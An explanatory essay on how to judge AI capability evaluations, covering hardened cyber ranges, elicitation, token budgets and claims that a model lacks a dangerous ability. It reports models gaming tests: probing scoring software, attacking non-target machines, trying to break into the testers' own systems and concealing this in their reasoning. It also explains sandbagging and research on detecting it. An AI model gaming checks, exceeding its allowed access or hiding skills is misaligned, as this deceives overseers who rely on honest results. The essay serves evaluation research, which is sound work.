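The best way to measure how much defenders matter is to run the same attack with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) did this with an AI agent as the defender. Attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time across the undefended scenarios and 0–55% of the time with the defender present. The study has ties to a company that sells cyber range exercises, and both attackers and defenders have improved since. But a drop of that size suggests that a score from an undefended range is a poor guide to how attackers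 would do against a network that somebody is actively protecting.

AISI has since built a much harder range, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. On 1 December, AISI reported the first results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for the models to find. A security company, SpecterOps, helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that detects and blocks attacks.

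OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. So AI models have now beaten more than just weakly defended ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several obstacles that Zero Energy still left out. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attacks. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security patches. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, which could help an attacker by leaving less to search or hinder one by offering fewer ways in.

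AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The models had no login details, but AISI says they in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do once inside, but much weaker evidence about whether they can break in. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

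Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models had no internet access and no human help, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might have improved their results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

Press coverage added another distortion. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, led with the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians were 15.4 hours and $168, which Constantin gives further down. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

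A fair headline would be "AI model takes over a hardened test network every time, with its safeguards off and no security team", which is still alarming.

### When a model finds a way around the test

Flaws in the test environment can also let a model pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. In many of AISI's hacking tasks, the model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. A model that gets the string from the scoring software earns the same point as one that breaks into the target.

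AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones.

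In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept working on it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish. They know of no successful cheating in those results, but they can't rule out cases they missed. AISI says cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

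Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating across large numbers of runs, but this misses some cases, so AISI's published rates are minimums. Someone judging a score should ask whether people read the transcripts, especially those of surprising successes.

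In a hacking test, cheating and skill can be hard to tell apart. AISI never meant the Astra models to exploit the router in Zero Energy, but a real attacker would have done the same, and AISI counted those runs as successes. In the airline test described earlier, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 failed for using a loophole that helped the customer. Readers need to know what a test's rules allowed, because what counts as success depends on them.

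Closing loopholes can make a test less realistic. AISI used to allow internet access in its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, it reported that agents in a few runs had used that access to act against real people outside the test. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model tested under the new rules may score lower than it would have in July only because it lacks a tool that attackers still have.

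## Checking how hard the testers tried

Two teams can give the same model the same tasks and tools and still get very different scores if one makes a single quick attempt and the other spends weeks looking for the best way to use the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which this kind of search, called elicitation, improved performance about as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

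### From better prompts to further training

The cheapest method is to rewrite the prompt, for example by asking the model to plan first or to split the task into parts. Gains are often small (step-by-step reasoning added 1.5 points to GPT-4o's MMLU score), but they can be large if the model had misread the task or refused it. A new prompt takes a few hours of staff time and costs almost nothing to run.

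Testers can also put a few solved examples in the prompt. These help most when the model has the skill but gives its answers in the wrong format. Somebody has to write good examples, and the model has to process them again with every question.

Tools can add much more. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested how well models judge scientific ideas. On one family of tasks, accuracy was near zero when models had to answer immediately, and about two-thirds when they could use tools to search a fixed collection of evidence over up to 50 messages. The benefit varied greatly between families. Someone has to build and debug the scaffold, and tools also allow the kinds of cheating described earlier.

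Extra attempts and larger token budgets need hardly any new ideas, only money.

The most demanding method is further training, or fine-tuning, in which testers adjust the model itself, usually with examples of the work they want. For tests of dangerous abilities, METR (2024) recommended at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Developers now do this before they release a model, but training aimed at a specific skill can still improve that skill. Such training requires data, computing power and a level of access that outside testers often lack. The score then applies to a modified model, which most customers can't get but someone who stole the original could make. METR (2024) therefore suggested leaving a safety margin for improvements that a developer or a thief might make after the test.

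Searching for the best method can also inflate a score. Suppose testers try 50 prompts, each on a new random set of 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 70% with every prompt. The highest score will be about 80%, purely by chance. Using the same questions for every prompt shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it.

The remedy is to choose the method using one set of questions and report the score on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the questions, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final test. It calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

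AISI's checklist for its own staff includes establishing a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot, fixing glaring failures, using tools properly and working through prompting techniques that might help. Staff report the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI admits that part of the work still depends on craft, so two careful teams can follow the same checklist and get different scores.

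### Twelve attempts at a 5% chance

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on one attempt. Its chance of failing that attempt is 1 − p. If it makes k independent attempts, its chance of failing all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case it succeeds at least once, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 12, the chance of failing every time is 0.95^12, or 54%, so pass@12 is 46%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 therefore has a nearly even chance of solving the task at least once in 12 attempts. But more often than not, testers who make 12 attempts will see no success, and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

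The formula works for a single task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that results followed the formula's pattern on each of 128 mathematics problems and each of 159 harmful requests that a model is supposed to refuse.

The pass@k formula fails for a whole benchmark because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that averages 5% success across 100 tasks might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case 12 attempts at each will solve about 46 of them. If it instead has a 50% chance on ten tasks and no chance on the other 90, 12 attempts at each will solve only ten. Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore gives the highest pass@k possible for that average, and the true figure is lower whenever difficulty varies.

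Working backwards from the success rate over many attempts to the rate per attempt is just as unreliable. In the earlier invented test, 70% of software faults were repaired in ten attempts. The formula would put the success rate per attempt at 11%, but the true rate was 45%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why scores keep rising slowly after hundreds of attempts. The model soon solves the easy tasks, which leaves a small group that it has only a tiny chance of solving on each attempt. With enough of these, the share of unsolved tasks shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If b is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved, a far slower decline than the formula gives for a single task.

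Attempts in the real world may not be independent either. A hacker who learns something from a failed first attempt has a better chance on the second, but one who sets off an alarm has a worse chance.

Pass@k is the right number for somebody who can try k times and recognise a success, as a hacker usually can when a break-in works. The single-attempt rate is right for somebody who gets one answer and has to rely on it. It also suits a patient who asks a chatbot ten times about a symptom, because the patient has no way to tell which answer is best.

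### What a larger token budget adds

A model can also use more tokens on a single attempt. Testers used to have little reason to allow this, because most models soon got stuck or lost track of what they had done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes benchmark scores that rose more slowly with each extra token and then levelled off.

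Newer models changed this, at least in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran, on their own private tasks, with models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and provided a tool that condensed the model's earlier work so the model could keep track of a long attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

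The gains were roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

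Each attempt was still cheap, with AISI's costing about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running 70 tasks five times each would cost about $3,500 per model, which is little for a large developer but substantial for a small outside team. Some newer evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. The software saved 57–97% of planned runs on public benchmarks in mathematics, science and writing. It doesn't shorten individual runs, so it won't help if a single attempt is already too expensive.

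### Five benchmarks, very different gains

The March study covered only hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. It learned whether each answer was right in only five of the ten attempts. The table shows how much the average score rose from the budget that published tests usually allow to the largest budget in the study.

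| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

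The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it is very uncertain.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports an apparently much larger effect on software tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. (AISI doesn't make clear whether that means 25 percentage points or a quarter more successes.) The two results are compatible, because published tests of these benchmarks use from about half a million to 16 million tokens. A score may badly understate a model's ability if the test's budget was near the low end of that range, but probably not if it was near the high end.

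On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a low budget is no reason to distrust a HealthBench score. AISI's explanation for the plateau is that extra effort helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and a model giving medical advice has nothing to run. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the knowledge, or that the grader or scaffold may have been at fault.

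These scores also count a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model couldn't identify it. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. A student using the model for homework would have nobody to mark each attempt. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because the attacker can see whether each attempt gained access.

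Testers with a fixed budget must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. Splitting the full budget into ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On the latter, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget exceeded roughly 23 million tokens, because a short attempt ends before the model has made much progress. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens. By then, though, making one attempt ten times longer helped less than keeping the best of ten separate attempts would have.

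### Why the longest tasks fail first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person needs, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a model can try a one-minute task many times but may run out partway through one that takes several hours. The test records a failure whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

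The relationship isn't the same everywhere. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, for most models, the tokens needed per correct answer on a set of mathematical programming problems rose more slowly than human solving time. Harder problems still needed more tokens, so a fixed token limit would affect them first, but less severely.

A token limit can therefore greatly change an estimated time horizon. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because it is probably longer than any task the models attempted. When AISI described these tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more.

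The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons appeared to double every eight months at the low limit, for example, they would appear to double about every five months at the high limit.

AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for its long-running trend, with good reason. Giving every model the same limit makes the results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI openly acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, so it is misleading to quote one of these horizons as the longest task a model can manage.

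### Whose budget should count

Tests with large budgets may instead overstate what some people could do with a model. An ordinary user takes the first answer, and a petty criminal won't pay for days of computing, so a 50-million-token attempt may score higher than either could.

Token prices weaken the complaint about criminals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three, and got less far than an Anthropic model released seven months earlier. A poor attacker can therefore afford plenty of tokens, but may have to use a less capable model.

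Rich attackers pose the reverse problem. Slides for Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, put the typical budget of a safety evaluation below $100 and the amount a government could easily spend at $10 million. These are a lecturer's round numbers, not measurements. But even if the ratio between them is overstated a hundredfold, a government could still spend a thousand times as much as the testers.

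No single budget suits all these people. The AI researcher Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues for publishing a curve that shows a model's score at each level of spending. A company with a dollar to spend per task can then check the low-spending end of the curve, and an official worried about foreign spies can check the high-spending end. If the curve is still rising where it ends, the last score is only a minimum for what the model can do.

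The curve can also show whether short or long attempts suit an attacker better. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If a million tokens cost 20 cents and every attempt uses its full budget, a short attempt costs 40 cents, or $8 per success, and a long one costs $10, or about $33 per success. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would do better to make a short attempt on each, but a spy who needs to get into one particular network may have to pay for a long one.

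In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) says that reporting a score at one reasonable level of spending is fine if more spending hardly changes the score. On HealthBench, for example, a curve of score against spending would add little.

Curves have weaknesses too. McFadyen and colleagues drew theirs from long attempts, by noting how many tokens the model used before it first got the right answer. METR points out that a worker who expects a week plans differently from one who expects a day. A model that knew it had only a million tokens might have used them better, so the curve may be too low at small token budgets. METR says nobody knows how large this effect is.

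Attackers are also limited by more than money. AISI's protocol distinguishes them by their skill in elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A curve made with a simple scaffold is a fair guide to what an unskilled attacker could do at each budget, but a skilled one might do better at every budget.

### When a model hides a skill

More tokens and attempts won't reveal much if a model is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A developer could train a model to sandbag, or a model could do it to pursue a goal of its own.

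Researchers study sandbagging by training models to hide skills they are known to have. A password-locked model answers correctly if the prompt contains a secret password and wrongly if it doesn't. Researchers can then test other methods of recovering the hidden ability by comparing the scores they produce with the model's score when given the password. If a model scores 80% with the password and 20% without it, a method that raises the score to 65% without the password has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

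Further training can recover such skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports success with this method but urges caution, because a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning. The study used one team of investigators and ten specially prepared models. Several other detection techniques looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the exercise, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

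Newer work looks for methods that need fewer resources. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses about 40 pairs of examples to compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, then uses the difference to restore the honest behaviour. According to its title, this worked as well as further training. For a password-locked model, however, the honest examples come from running it with the password.

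*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that a tester who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Its method doesn't use the password. The researchers write the start of the model's answer themselves, which restores part of the hidden skill, and then look for the internal components that behave differently when they do this.

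Locks are harder to break when researchers use circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal workings, as well as its answers, to change when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting* presents models locked this way as the limit of its method.

A score that stays low after further training is better evidence that the model lacks the skill than one that stays low after a few new prompts. It still isn't proof, because researchers have mostly tested these methods on models they had deliberately trained to hide a skill.

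## Judging claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

When a developer says that a new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the evidence is usually a set of tests on which the model did badly. Getting from those tests to that claim takes an argument in four steps:

1. The model scored low on a test.
2. The test is easier than the real harm, so any model that could do the harm could also pass the test.
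3. The testers got the model's best performance, so if it could have passed, it would have.
4. Therefore the model can't do the harm.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. Readers can usually check the first from the published scores, but they have to judge the second and third for themselves. If each of those two has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that both are true is only 81%.

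### What breaks each step

The first step fails when the score isn't low, which happens more often as models become too capable for their tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and reported that it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert opinion about how the model works, not the result of a failed test.

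The second step fails when the test requires something that causing the real harm doesn't. For example, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in office systems that some attackers could bypass. People can also do the parts of a job that the model can't. And Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that narrowly fails at every component skill may learn what it lacks from material it reads during the task.

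The third step fails when testers don't try hard enough. On CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark from Meta, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Barnett and Thiergart report that when researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The step would also fail if a model hid its skills on purpose.

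Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing can't put an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right if the limit has to be certain, but a model's failure on a test can still be evidence that it lacks an ability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and suppose models without the ability always fail the test. If the testers are thorough and a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the reader's estimate to about 5%. If they are careless and such a model would fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 38%.

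### What three companies published in 2025

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish test results meant to show that their models aren't too dangerous to release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website about AI companies' safety practices, reviewed them in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint was that the models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous abilities, and the companies didn't explain why the results indicated safety.

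OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case. OpenAI reported four tests of biology knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, or becoming too easy to be useful. It matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with making known biological threats, and that such help would put them over its threshold for high risk. OpenAI didn't explain how it knew that o3 was still below that threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

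If a test is easier than causing the real harm, it can show that a model lacks the dangerous ability only if the model fails. Once o3 had passed such a test, OpenAI needed a different argument, perhaps that a beginner with expert advice would still fail in a real laboratory. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI didn't offer one.

The other two companies' biology reports had similar gaps. DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks, but it shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant or which tests mattered most. It also stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which is weak reassurance because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might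 be dangerous.

OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them, but it didn't give Opus 4's scores. Stein-Perlman accepted that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though DeepMind hadn't said what score it would consider worrying.

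He also argued that the companies were getting less out of their models than users could. Anthropic had claimed to show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take a person 2–8 hours. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert, Anthropic reported 0.24 for this model and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. But METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That is 0.30 more than Anthropic got from the same model, and ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

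Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable because its infrastructure differed from METR's, and that it aimed to reduce the differences. Stein-Perlman suspected weaker elicitation but allowed that there might be a good explanation. Differences in how the two organisations reported scores could explain some of the gap. Even so, when one tester gets more than twice the other's score from the same model, readers can't assume that the lower score is the best the model can do.

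The number of attempts also mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic gave models one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time could probably be improved easily. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

Some readers of the review defended the companies. One argued that high thresholds are reasonable because tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, so a good score means less than it seems to. The same reader couldn't see why Anthropic then considered Opus 4 possibly dangerous but not Sonnet 4. Another said Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown security flaws, and anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill.

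Stein-Perlman's criticism that reports don't explain their conclusions is stronger than his criticism of their elicitation, because anyone can check whether an explanation is there. He called his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked and said that public information didn't allow a systematic analysis, so those examples can't support his broader view that reported abilities are substantially below the true ones. A conclusion can also be correct when the argument for it is bad. After better testing raised a score on Meta's benchmark from 5% to 100%, he thought Meta's reason for calling the model safe was wrong but still believed the model wasn't dangerous.

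### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model that does well on written biology tests helps a beginner in a real laboratory, which was the step missing from OpenAI's argument. Between June and August 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

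The researchers randomly chose 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

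"AI gives novices no significant help in the laboratory" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean no help at all. So few people finished in either group that the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the 6.6% seen without it, or raising it to about 17%. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

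The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

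Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

OpenAI's unexplained judgement about o3 looks roughly right, because models with expert-level scores on written tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. But OpenAI released o3 before the trial began, and the test results it published at the time couldn't have established this.

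The participants may not have got the best out of the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

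The trial also can't show what later models could do. Models from late 2026 are far more capable, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or as a guide to models with extra tools built around them.

The trial also doesn't cover people with scientific training, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. They are a real concern. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

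The trial was easier than a complete project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work. It was harder in other ways, because participants couldn't study at home or ask another person for help and had to stop after eight weeks, limits that someone with a year to spend wouldn't face.

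### From "it can't" to "we can't rule it out"

In 2025, developers began to rely less on the inability argument. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). It therefore released the model with stricter protections, called ASL-3. This decision needed much less evidence than a claim of inability would have, because Anthropic didn't have to show whether the model was dangerous or safe.

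In August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that AI companies had started to call their safeguards "load-bearing", meaning that the case for releasing the model would fail without them.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose skill is now the main barrier to developing new ones.

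In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold, and that as a precaution it treated its recent models as having CB-1 abilities. It described the remaining risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible" in April and "low, but still not negligible" in September.

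Treating a model as dangerous is a precaution, so a headline such as "Anthropic admits its AI can help make bioweapons" would go too far. "Anthropic says its AI is safe to release" would leave out that the safety depends on the protections. Anthropic says that once protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a sensible use of staff, but it gives outsiders less evidence about what the model could do if the protections failed.

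An argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards, rather than because it lacks a dangerous ability, depends on different assumptions. The filters have to catch dangerous requests even when users try to trick them, the people Anthropic exempts from the filters have to be trustworthy, and nobody can steal the model itself. Anthropic says that strong safeguards allow it to offer Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone. The argument for Mythos 5.2 depends more on whom Anthropic approves and on what the model can't do.

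The protections can also change after release. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests because they had been stopping too much harmless work. It still barred some research with possible military uses (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes an attempt to track such changes by regularly giving models the same 542 biology prompts. Most models' results barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That may be purely an improvement, since filters that refuse harmless questions hinder researchers. Even so, a safeguard test from launch day may not describe the product a month later.

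### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Anthropic still makes an inability claim about CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, that model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical questions and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

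This card addresses some of the complaints Stein-Perlman made in 2025. It defines the threshold, prints the scale that outside experts used, and identifies the version of the model they tested. The scale for the model's helpfulness runs from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, and no expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

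Other results in the card are less reassuring. In one exercise, five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. Five teams is a very small sample, and protecting a crop isn't the same as designing a weapon. But the model largely replaced specialists in this exercise, and CB-2 is about whether a model can do that.

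The third step of the argument is also weak. Participants mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 prepared by Anthropic without the usual refusals. Anthropic considers this version representative, but says some of the poor judgement may be worse than in the ordinary model. If so, part of the weakness Anthropic cites as evidence of inability comes from the version it tested.

In November, Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which no team's plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. The teams also had practical problems that Anthropic attributed partly to its software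 and tools. A determined user might fix these problems, so they are weak evidence of what the model can't do.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision and thinks there is only a small chance this model crossed the threshold. But the numbers rise with each new model, and he complains that Anthropic hasn't said how high they would have to go for a model to cross it. He expects a sudden jump at some point, when a model or a clever user overcomes the remaining weaknesses, and he isn't convinced these tests would reveal it in advance. He raised a similar worry earlier in 2026, writing in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had made the right decision about that model but that its process was breaking down.

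Barnett and Thiergart give reasons to share this doubt. Developers hope to see weaker warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. These signs may come too late if the ability develops between two rounds of testing, and they may give no warning if they appear at the same time as the ability. A better scaffold could also bring out both at once in a model that has already passed its tests.

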